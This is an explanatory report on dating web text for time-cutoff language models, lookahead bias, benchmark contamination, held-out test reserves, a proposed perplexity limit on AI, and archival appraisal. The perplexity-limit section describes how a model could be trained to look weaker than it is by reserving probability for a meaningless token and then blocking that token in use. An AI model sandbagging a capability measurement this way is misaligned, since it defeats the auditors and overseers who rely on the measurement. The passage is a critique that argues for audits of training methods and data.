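| Stated publication date | The author or the site's software | When the site says the text first appeared | Owners can change it, and may have edited the text since |
| Server date (the "Last-Modified" header) | The site's server | When the file last changed | Servers that build pages on request often leave it out or give the current time |
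| Capture date | The crawler | That the text existed by then | The text may be much older |

Of the three dates, only the stated date is meant to show when the text was written, but just 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had one. The server date is more useful for old, hand-made pages, because each is a file that changes only when its owner edits it. Even then, moving the site to a new server can reset the date on every file.

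The capture date, which a site's owner can't easily falsify, can also support a stated date. If a page is dated 12 March 2009 and a crawler fetched it three days later, the stated date is probably right, and the owner had little time to edit the text. If the first capture is from 2020, the owner had eleven years to change the text without changing the date.

Repeated captures of a page, unlike a single capture, can also give an earliest date for when text was added. If a crawler fetched a page in March and again in June 2014, and one paragraph appears only in the June copy, somebody must have added it between the two visits, although they may have copied it from an older source.

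### A page from 1998 in a crawl from 2015

Sorting a corpus by capture date leaves out text that was written before the cutoff but crawled after it. For example, a modem repair guide written in 1998 and first captured in 2015 is safe to use in a model with a 2005 or 2015 cutoff, but this method would exclude it from the 2005 model. A corpus with an early cutoff therefore loses a lot of text that belongs in it, and keeps only text from pages that crawlers had reached by then.

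The 2015 date does more harm when someone wants to know how people wrote in 2015. A linguist would count the guide's seventeen-year-old vocabulary as current. If people used a word 10 times per million words in earlier years and 40 times in 2015, a 2015 crawl with a third of its pages from those earlier years and the rest from 2015 would contain the word 30 times per million. Mixing the years would make changes in language look smaller and later than they were.

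The guide would also be a bad test for a model whose training data ends in 2014, because that data may include a copy from another site.

Builders can date some text more precisely by choosing sources such as Wikipedia, which saves every version of each article with the time of the edit. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, the twelve small English models in the TiMaGPT series were trained on Wikipedia as it stood at cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, along with dated news. Other builders have to estimate dates. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a project on Classical Chinese, used a language model to sort books by date, so the accuracy of its cutoff depends on that model's judgement.

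### Lookahead bias and the models built to avoid it

Economists have built many of the dated models, because they want to test forecasts on past events. Suppose a researcher asks a current model to read news from early 2008 and predict share prices. The model may have learned about the crash in training, so a correct answer doesn't show that it could have predicted one. This is lookahead bias, and it makes a method look better in tests on old data than it would be in use:

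measured error = true error on unseen cases − effect of leakage

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal version of this equation. The last term disappears if the model has learned nothing about the test cases, which is true of a model trained only on text that predates them, as long as that text is dated correctly.

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. They filtered the text by crawl date, rounded to the year. They acknowledge that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but they only needed to exclude text written after the cutoff.

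To check the cutoffs, they measured how well each model predicted company news headlines from every quarter between 2013 and 2024. The 2020 model's perplexity rose steadily from around 2020, as expected if it had seen no later text. The other models showed the same pattern around their own cutoffs.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained one model on FineWeb in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. (The abstract of their working paper describes monthly copies.) Their larger model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. One training run produces the whole series, but the later copies have had more training than the earlier ones, so a difference between years could come from the newer text or from the extra training. DatedGPT avoids this problem by training every model on the same amount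 of text.

Kelly and colleagues call FineWeb's dates publication timestamps, while Yan and colleagues correctly describe the dates in FineWeb-Edu as crawl dates. The cutoff holds either way, but mistaking crawl dates for publication dates would make the text seem newer than it is.

Dated models can be reasonably capable. On seven standard tests, the 2024 copy of the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1%, compared with 66.1% for Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama and 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion. It almost matched them on practical reasoning about everyday objects but was far behind on easy science questions. The cutoff can't explain the gap to Llama, because Meta released Llama in early 2023 and so trained it on older text. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. DatedGPT is a better guide to the effect of an early cutoff because it keeps the amount of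 text the same. Its 2013 model averaged 39.4% on a similar set of tests, and its 2024 model averaged 41.8%.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series of models that reaches further back, with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Its training data included archived news and scientific papers as well as old web pages. Researchers then trained versions that follow instructions and asked them to complete sentences about American presidents and major events. For events before each model's cutoff, the models got 67 of 83 answers right about presidents and 76 of 80 about other events. They got none right for events after the cutoff. The questions covered only six elections and six major events, so the test would miss later information about less famous events that had leaked into the training data.

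### How much does it help to have seen the future?

Yan and colleagues measured lookahead bias with 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company on one day. They asked a model whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the share price, then compared the answers with the next day's returns. For the fair test, they gave each year's headlines to a model with a cutoff one year earlier, and for the biased test, they gave all the headlines to the 2024 model.

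The table gives the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. This ratio is the average return divided by how much returns vary, so higher is better.

| Model | Earlier cutoff | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Kelly and colleagues' 4B, base | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| Kelly and colleagues' 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 |
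| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT, base | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The researchers also estimated how much the 2024 model's answers added to those of the earlier model. If F is the earlier model's answer and B the 2024 model's, they fitted:

next-day return = β₁ × F + β₂ × (B − F) + other terms

For the instruction-tuned DatedGPT, a one-standard-deviation difference between the two answers was associated with an extra return of 26.4 basis points (0.264%), called the lookahead premium.

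The premium probably overstates the bias. Rearranging the formula gives (β₁ − β₂) × F + β₂ × B, so β₂ is the weight on the 2024 model's answer once the earlier model's answer is known. Two analysts with the same information would make different mistakes, so averaging their opinions would usually beat relying on one. Likewise, β₂ could be positive even if the 2024 model had memorized nothing about the outcomes. Testing a second model with the same early cutoff would show how much of the premium comes from this averaging effect. The 2024 model may also be better at interpreting headlines, since it did better than the 2013 model on the general tests. Yan and colleagues consider better data an unlikely explanation because every model was trained on the same amount of text, but the later text may still have been more useful.

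Other tests found less bias. Kelly and colleagues chose monthly portfolios using lists of numbers that summarized news articles from 2014 to May 2020. Models that had seen the whole period had no clear advantage over those that hadn't. A study by He and colleagues found that their 2024 model wasn't the best at judging headlines from every earlier year, as it should have been if knowing the outcomes helped much. Their dated models achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, or 54% of the 1.76 from a larger model without a date limit. They conclude that at least 54% of the larger model's success didn't depend on leakage.

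These results fit the view in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* that the size of the bias depends on the model and the task. A model judging a single headline can easily use a remembered price jump, but it has less opportunity to do so when a monthly portfolio is built from many articles. Researchers can't know in advance whether a given test is safe from this bias, so they need dated models as a check, even if the bias often turns out to be small. Training those models requires dated text from every year researchers might want to study.

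### Keeping older text out

Some researchers also want to exclude text that is too old. Kakhbod and Li (*NoLBERT*, 2025) point out that "running a program" meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. A model trained on text from both periods may blend the two meanings, which they call lookback bias. To avoid it, they trained a small model with 109 million parameters only on text from 1976 to 1995.

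They tested the model on 20 words whose meanings had changed since 1995, such as "token", which can be a token of gratitude or a unit of cryptocurrency. On average, the model gave the right word about 16 times as much probability in a sentence with the older meaning as in one with the newer meaning (a difference of 2.78 in natural logarithms). For 20 words whose meanings had changed since the nineteenth century, it favored the meaning from its own period by a factor of about 13. GPT-5 wrote the test sentences, so the results depend partly on how GPT-5 represents old usage.

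A single capture date isn't enough to build a corpus like this, because the text may have been written long before it was captured. Kakhbod and Li relied on patents, parliamentary debates, films and other sources with known dates. A similar corpus of web writing from 2010 to 2015 would require stated dates or repeated captures.

### talkie, a model from 1930

The largest model trained only on old text is one that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford announced in April 2026 in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that cutoff because works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

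To measure the effect of the old text, the team trained a second model on FineWeb with the same architecture and the same amount of compute. On average, talkie did worse than this model, especially on knowledge questions. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text's age, because FineWeb also covers different subjects and contains no scanning errors.

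The style of the test questions also affects a model's score. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. They had Claude rewrite test questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a current model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Standard tests therefore understate what models trained on old text can do, and may overstate how well current models read old documents.

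The talkie team also tested whether models trained on text from before digital computers could write Python. Each model saw a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, but they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model seems to have recognized that decoding reverses encoding. The same answer from a web-trained model wouldn't be evidence of this, because the model may have seen the answer in training.

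Another test measured how surprising later history was to talkie. The team took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from *The New York Times* and calculated:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length in bytes

A higher number means the text was less predictable to the model. A rise of 0.2 bits per byte adds up to 20 bits over a 100-byte description, which makes the text about a million times less probable. For talkie, the number rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

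Unfamiliar words could cause some of that rise, even if the model could roughly predict what might happen. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia. The historical models' surprise rose around their cutoffs, while a current Llama model's surprise stayed flat or fell slightly for recent decades, so the rise isn't simply due to descriptions of recent events being harder to predict.

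The talkie team hoped to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 in summer 2026, and estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text. In September, the team's page still described the model as planned, and no larger successor seems to have appeared since.

### How later text gets into an old corpus

talkie knows some things that happened after 1930. *Introducing talkie* prints an answer that names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists several New Deal laws. The caption attributes the answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, and the main text to an earlier version with 7 billion. The larger model also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

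This is temporal leakage, and the team describes two main causes. A modern document may have the wrong date in its catalog record, or an old book may contain an introduction or footnotes added later. The team had trained software to recognize documents containing word sequences from after 1930, but it missed some. He et al. warn that scanned print can also get the wrong date during digitization.

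Luo and colleagues traced how TypewriterLM had learned about two events after its cutoff, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both leaks came from volumes in long-running series, which the library's records dated by the year the series began. The 1964 volume of a journal founded in 1890 would therefore be dated 1890. Libraries also add ownership stamps and catalog numbers to old books, and another historical model learned to write "Digitized by Google".

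To measure leakage, the researchers asked several models about 1,744 of the Wikipedia events and had a current model judge the answers. The instruction-tuned talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and about nine (0.9%) of the 1,025 events after it.

More than nine later events may have leaked into the corpus. If talkie gets only about half of the events in its corpus right, nine correct answers suggest that the corpus mentions at least 17 or so later events. The number could be larger still, because old newspapers describe a famous event before 1931 many times, while a leaked event may appear only once. But the standard for a correct answer was fairly loose, so some of the nine could be lucky guesses. When the judge also required the right year, talkie got no later events right.

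Outsiders can't easily trace talkie's leaks the way Luo and colleagues traced their own, because as of May 2026 its Hugging Face page offered three models but no public dataset.

Web pages, like books reprinted with a later introduction, can contain text newer than their stated date. An article from 2009 may have reader comments from 2013, a sidebar with this week's headlines and an editor's note from 2018. If a corpus builder sorts by the article's stated date, all of this later text would end up in the 2009 corpus. Sorting by capture date prevents this, but it puts the article in a later year.

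Leakage can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions. The usual examples come from people or models today, so they carry modern facts and habits. Developers of dated models have tried several ways around this:

- He and colleagues kept only examples that GPT-4.1 judged, with full confidence, to contain no knowledge from after 1999.
- Yan and colleagues made about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's pages, and a program rejected any pair that used words from outside the page, apart from common function words.
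- The talkie team used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter writing, but then had Claude judge the model's answers. An early version came out of that training writing in listicles.

Old question sites and forums could provide better examples, because people wrote both the questions and the answers at a known time. One user on talkie's Hugging Face page has suggested Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web and whose posts carry the date they were sent. A preserved copy of Yahoo Answers could provide examples from later years.

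### The cost of bad transcription

Everything in talkie's corpus was originally on paper, so the team depended on optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn images of pages into text. Conventional OCR makes many mistakes with old type and complicated layouts. In one machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, stray symbols break up the words and pieces of neighboring lines run together.

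Levine and colleagues measured the damage by training models on different transcriptions of the same texts and averaging the results of 63 tests.

| Transcription | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Conventional OCR | 30% |
| The same, cleaned with simple text rules | 68% |
| Human transcription | 100% |

Simple rules thus recovered more than half of the loss. Newer systems based on language models read old pages more accurately, but the team found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts. Such insertions would damage a dated corpus more than misspellings do, because an invented sentence looks like good text. The team is developing its own OCR system for historical documents and plans to transcribe the whole corpus again.

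Most web pages don't need transcribing because their text is already digital. But clubs, parishes and local councils often post scanned newsletters, and today's transcriptions of these contain errors. An archive should keep the scans with the text so that somebody can transcribe them again later.

### What dated models need from archives

Corpus builders need a reliable timestamp for every capture and a record of when a crawler first and last found each text.

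Builders also need the text exactly as the server sent it. The Wayback Machine adds its own toolbar when it displays a page. A model of 2004 trained on copies of the displayed pages could learn the toolbar's text, much as the historical model learned Google's scanning notice. Raw captures in WARC files avoid this. Corrections, dates worked out by software and new transcriptions are useful, but they should go in separate files that a builder can ignore.

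Uneven coverage is harder to fix. TypewriterLM's corpus has much more text from the nineteenth century than from the eighteenth, and 97.7% of it comes from Harvard's library. The corpus therefore represents 1913 mostly through texts that American and British publishers printed and Harvard collected.

The web record is uneven too. Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, and DatedGPT seems to show the effect. Its base models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, rose by 2.0 points between the 2016 and 2017 cutoffs, and by no more than about one point in any other year. This is only one test, so the timing may be a coincidence, but differences between models from consecutive years may reflect changes in the crawler more than changes in the world. An archive could help by crawling the same few thousand sites every year, with the same settings, alongside its main crawl.

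## What text has to be kept apart for testing?

A fair test needs text that developers haven't trained on, so collectors have to keep some text out of open crawls. This reserve can be very small.

### How contamination changes scores

Test contamination is often accidental. Somebody posts a test's questions online, a crawler fetches the page, and a developer trains on it along with billions of others. If the author later deletes the page, the crawled copy remains public. Developers can search their corpora for the questions, but a search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases.

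One way to measure the effect is to write a new test that closely matches an old one. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a public test from 2021. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading companies' models dropped little or not at all. Models more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to drop more, so memorization probably explains part of the difference.

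Another 2024 experiment, led by Sebastian Bordt, deliberately put test questions into the training data of small models. This raised their scores, but the gain could disappear, even for questions repeated 144 times, if the models trained on more than five times the usual amount of text for their size. A stray copy early in a very long training run may therefore do little harm. A copy near the end is presumably worse, because less training follows it.

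A model can also do well on new questions that resemble its training text. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compared the word frequencies of training corpora and standard tests. Models scored better on a test when its word frequencies more closely matched those of their training corpus. Even without contamination, then, a reserve drawn from the same kinds of pages as the training corpus can't show how a model handles unfamiliar writing.

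### Ways to keep test text unseen

The simplest way to test a model on text it hasn't trained on is to use text written after its training data was collected. But new pages can include reposted old text, and developers will probably train their next models on those pages. Models from different years then need different test texts, so a change in scores may come from the texts rather than the models.

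New human-written text is also getting harder to find. Generated text is usually easier for language models to predict, so including it can distort test results. Suppose a model needs 0.8 bits per byte for human text and 0.5 for generated text. If the AI-written share of the test pages rises from 10% to 35%, the average falls from 0.77 to about 0.70 without any improvement in the model. Filtering the pages with a detector can make the model look worse than it is, because some detectors flag predictable text and would also remove the human pages that are easiest to predict. Collectors of new test text therefore need evidence from the writers or publishers that people wrote it.

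An embargo keeps text unpublished until a set date, after which testers need new text. Scale AI, for example, withheld its mathematics problems and planned to release them later. But embargoing an archive's copy of a public page doesn't keep the text secret, because other crawlers may already have fetched the original. Embargoes work better for text that has never been public, such as letters, or posts that members of a private forum agree to contribute.

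A sealed collection stays permanently with a trusted holder, who publishes only the scores. The holder's independence from developers matters. In January 2025 the research organization Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Even an independent holder usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. To keep the questions secret, the holder needs to run the model on its own computers or have a way to stop the developer from storing them. The holder should also limit how often a developer can request a score, since a developer with unlimited attempts could pick the model version that happens to suit the test.

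A test's creators can put a marker string in its files to ask developers to leave them out of training. The organizers of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, used a long random identifier that developers could search for. If a model can complete the identifier, it has almost certainly seen it in training, because the string is too long and random to guess. But the method works only if developers cooperate and filter carefully, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 said that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data by accident. The marker is also lost when somebody copies a question without it, or when extraction software removes it as clutter. It is a useful extra precaution for a public test, but it can't keep the text secret.

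### Perplexity and bits per byte

Testers can also use held-out text without writing any questions, by measuring how well a model predicts it. As Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains, the usual calculation starts with the average negative log-likelihood per token, also called the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability of each token, given the text before it)

perplexity = e^loss

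Here N is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. If two models each need 7,200 bits to encode the same 9,000-byte passage, the model whose tokenizer cuts it into smaller pieces has the lower perplexity, because the same number of bits is spread over more tokens.

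| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Bits per token | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| Bits per byte | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Models A and B predict the passage equally well, but B's perplexity is less than half of A's. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, also corrects for tokenizers. After the correction, Meta's Llama Scout performed much worse than models with far fewer active parameters.

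Bits per byte still can't be compared directly across languages. In the standard encoding, most letters take one byte in English, two in Arabic and three in Tamil, so testers should report each language separately.

A model's score also depends on how much earlier text it is given. In Hugging Face's example, GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia articles drops from over 19 to about 16.5 when the windows of text overlap, because the model then has more context for each prediction. A shared test therefore needs a fixed rule for how much context the model gets.

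### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each increase.

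OpenAI also published scores for its own models, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. These scores must be log-perplexity (the same as the loss), because perplexity can't be below 1. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki named no first limit. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token limit would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for.

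Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve the model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests.

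| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

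According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan also objects that developers can change a model's measured perplexity through the training setup or the format of the evaluation. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could still be very capable but would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text.

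A developer could make a model look weaker in a less obvious way by training it to give 10% of its probability to a meaningless token at every step. This would raise its log-perplexity by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, so a model at 0.70 would score about 0.81. The developer could block the token whenever the model answered a user, which would leave its abilities almost unchanged.

Developers want high scores on most tests, so contamination helps them. Under a perplexity limit, they would instead benefit from making a model look worse. Keeping the test text secret would stop them from making a model bad at only those documents, but not from using tricks that work on any text. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal hidden abilities. They still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules.

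Kaplan is right that a perplexity limit alone would miss too much. But a capability index also depends on tests that developers haven't trained on, so replacing perplexity with one would still require secret test material.

### What text a shared yardstick would need

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Private code works well for tracking one company's models because it is unlikely to be on the web. But to compare companies, OpenAI would have to share the code or rivals would have to hand over their models. Performance on code is also weak evidence of how well a model predicts a Tamil newspaper or a village forum.

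The small size of the held-out set may also make measurements on it unreliable. Cotra and colleagues found that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of this curve could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data. A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have affected the curve.

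Larsen and colleagues think a third party could "pretty easily" make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. They are probably right about collecting enough text, but keeping it unseen would be harder. Nobody outside the companies knows which pages their crawlers have fetched, so even a forum that closed in 2012 may be in a company's private corpus. Text that has existed only on paper is less likely to have been collected, and a test set is small enough for people to transcribe by hand. But paper can't entirely replace web writing, because people write differently in a parish newsletter than on a forum. For informal writing, collectors could ask members of private forums for old posts.

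The test text should also come from many periods and languages, with results reported separately for each. A model trained on recent pages may predict a 2026 document better simply because those pages describe the same events. If the model improves on text from 2026 but not on text from 2006, newer training data is a likely explanation.

### How large a test reserve has to be

The size of the reserve depends on how much scores vary between documents and how precise the average needs to be. Suppose a model's bits per byte vary between documents with a standard deviation of 0.3, and testers want a 95% margin of error of 0.01:

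n = (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.01)² ≈ 3,457

About 3,500 independent documents would therefore be enough. Covering 100 combinations of language and period would take 350,000 documents. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total 350 million tokens, or about 1.6 billion bytes at the same number of bytes per token as Olmo 3's text. That is about 0.004% of the 8.1 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's deduplicated text.

A margin of 0.01 bits per byte may still be too wide to enforce a limit. Since early 2026, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year. If the figures use natural logarithms and a token averages four bytes, this equals about 0.056 bits per byte a year, so 0.01 is roughly two months of progress. Halving the margin would take four times as many documents, about 14,000 per combination. Comparing two models takes far fewer, because both can be tested on the same documents. If the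 difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 100 documents give a margin of 0.01.

The calculation assumes that the documents are independent, but pages from one site often share authors, subjects and templates. Suppose testers take 35 pages from each of 100 sites, and the correlation between pages on the same site is 0.2. The sample is then only as precise as one of 3,500 / (1 + 34 × 0.2), or about 450, independent pages, and the margin grows to 0.028. Taking one page from each of 3,500 sites avoids this problem, but it doesn't correct the bias from leaving out sites that the collectors never found. A larger sample from the same crawl would reduce the margin but not that bias.

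A reserve for a large language would use almost none of its training text, so most of the effort should go into choosing the documents and keeping them secret. Small languages have less text available, and a typical crawl contains only about 2,000 pages in Fijian, fewer than the 3,500 needed for one combination. Accepting a margin of 0.03 would reduce the requirement to about 385 documents, and speakers could supply some of them from private or printed sources.

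The holder should divide the reserve into sealed batches, so that a leak from one doesn't ruin the others. Ten batches of 350,000 documents each would be only about 0.04% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. For each batch, the holder can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. When the holder opens a batch, outsiders can use the hash to check that it contains the text that was sealed.

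## How do archivists decide what to keep?

Archivists use the term "appraisal" for judging which records are worth keeping, and they have disagreed about it for a century. Some think archivists shouldn't select at all. Others select by likely research use, by the importance of whoever made the records, or partly by chance. Archivists developed most of these ideas for paper government records, but web archives now use versions of them, and people who filter training corpora make similar choices.

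An imaginary web forum makes the methods easier to compare. It serves a rural valley in northern England and will close next month after 23 years. Its members have written 600,000 posts in 40,000 threads, on 60,000 pages. It has boards for village news, planning disputes, items for sale and jokes, and a private board for moderators. In one long thread, members describe a flood hour by hour.

### Jenkinson's case against selection

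Hilary Jenkinson of Britain's Public Record Office published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, when the First World War had produced about as many records as the office already held. As Tschan (2002) explains in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, Jenkinson valued archives as impartial evidence because people had made and kept them for their own business, without thinking of historians. He thought an archivist who picked out the important documents would weaken that evidence by adding a personal judgement. He also doubted that anyone could predict what historians would want.

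Jenkinson still accepted that offices had to throw records away. He wanted the office that made them to do it, according to its business needs, before the archivist received anything. His "Golden Rule" was that if an accident wiped out the entire staff, their successors should be able to carry on from the files.

Under this rule, the forum's administrators would decide what to keep, based on what a new team would need: the database of posts and accounts, the rules, the list of banned members and the moderators' discussions. The archivist would keep everything they handed over. This would save the moderators' private board, which no crawler can reach and which may explain why some threads disappeared. But the rule assumes an office that expects to continue. An owner who is closing a forum has no successor to prepare for and may just cancel the hosting.

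Jenkinson's point about impartiality applies well to old web text. Someone who asked about a broken boiler in 2009 wasn't writing for historians or model developers, so the post is good evidence of how people ordinarily wrote. A collector who kept only the best-written posts would lose some of that evidence.

### Schellenberg's tests of value

Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives took nearly the opposite view to Jenkinson. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, Schellenberg (1956) argued that archivists had to destroy some records, because governments couldn't afford to keep them all and scholars couldn't find their way through them. He was working with far more paper than Jenkinson. According to Tschan, the US federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history.

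Schellenberg separated the value that records have for the office that made them from their value to everyone else, which he divided into two kinds. Records have evidential value if they show how an organization was set up and how it worked. They have informational value if they contain information about people, places or events, regardless of who made them.

A small selection can preserve most of the evidential value. The Office of Price Administration controlled American prices in the Second World War, and less than 1% of its records were enough to document its main programs. For the forum, an archivist might keep the founding posts, the rules, the moderators' main decisions and the closure notice.

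For informational value, Schellenberg proposed three tests:

- Uniqueness: does the same information exist elsewhere in an equally complete and usable form?
- Form: is the information concentrated, and can other people use the records easily?
- Importance: who is likely to need the information, and for what?

Schellenberg advised archivists to apply the importance test last, because they can check the other two against facts. The flood thread would probably pass all three. The planning disputes might fail the uniqueness test if the council had published every objection. The sale board is harder to judge, because each advertisement contains little information, but together they show what people in the valley owned and what a used tractor cost. He recognized that records can be valuable as a group, but for ordinary economic matters he usually preferred a summary, such as a table of prices.

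That preference is hard to justify now. Schellenberg considered punch cards and tapes poor candidates for an archive because people needed expensive equipment to read them. Now a cheap computer can search 600,000 posts in minutes, and a table of tractor prices would be useless to someone studying how sellers wrote. The uniqueness test is easier to defend. An archivist using it would choose the forum over another large collection of hotel reviews, as long as they knew what other collections held.

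Schellenberg also described a much simpler rule, which archivists in several countries had proposed, of keeping every record made before a certain date: 1700 in Germany, 1750 in England, 1830 in France and 1861 in Italy. The US National Archives kept almost everything that survived from before the Civil War. These dates were based on scarcity, since few other sources survived from earlier periods. The November 2022 cutoff for web text is based on doubts about the authorship of later pages, and pages from 2021 are not scarce. A web cutoff based on scarcity would be much earlier, perhaps around 2000, when crawlers were capturing far fewer pages.

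### Starting with society instead of documents

Terry Cook of the National Archives of Canada thought archivists should study society before looking at records. Archivists using his method, macroappraisal, first ask which functions matter in a society, who carries them out, and how they affect citizens. They then look for the records that best document those functions. Cook's *Macroappraisal in Theory and Practice* explains why he and his colleagues no longer found Schellenberg's approach convincing. *From the Top Down* reports that the National Archives of Canada had used macroappraisal since 1991.

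An archivist using macroappraisal would start by listing what people in the valley needed to do, such as warn each other of danger, govern themselves, trade and spread news, rather than by reading the forum's threads. If the local newspaper closed in 2012, the forum may have replaced it as a source of news, so the village news board would matter more from that year on. The archivist would probably discard the forum's jokes, but its threads on planning would add residents' views to the decisions documented in the council's files.

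Critics replied that macroappraisal only moves the value judgement to a higher level. Tschan quotes Terry Eastwood, who asked what a creator's importance should be measured against, and Luciana Duranti, who objected that the method assumes important creators produce valuable records. The forum's joke board, for example, has no obvious social function, so macroappraisal could discard it, even though it might be the only place where people wrote in the valley's dialect.

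In *Who Controls the Past*, Helen Samuels (1986), an archivist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that archivists could keep only a small part of modern documentation and lacked techniques for choosing it. She proposed documentation strategy, in which archivists, record creators and historians choose a subject or region, agree on what people should be able to learn about it later, and compare that with what people are recording.

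Such a group should have started work on the valley years before the forum closed. It might have found many posts by retired homeowners and very few by teenagers or seasonal farm workers from abroad. It would have kept the forum's best boards and tried to fill the gaps, perhaps by interviewing the workers.

Documentation strategy is the only one of these methods that deals with things nobody wrote down, but it takes years of cooperation. *Acquiring archives* (Millar, 2017) reports that some archivists also object to it because they think an archivist should keep records rather than make them. Interviews also lack the impartiality Jenkinson valued, because people speak differently when they know they are speaking to an archive.

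### Sampling bulky records

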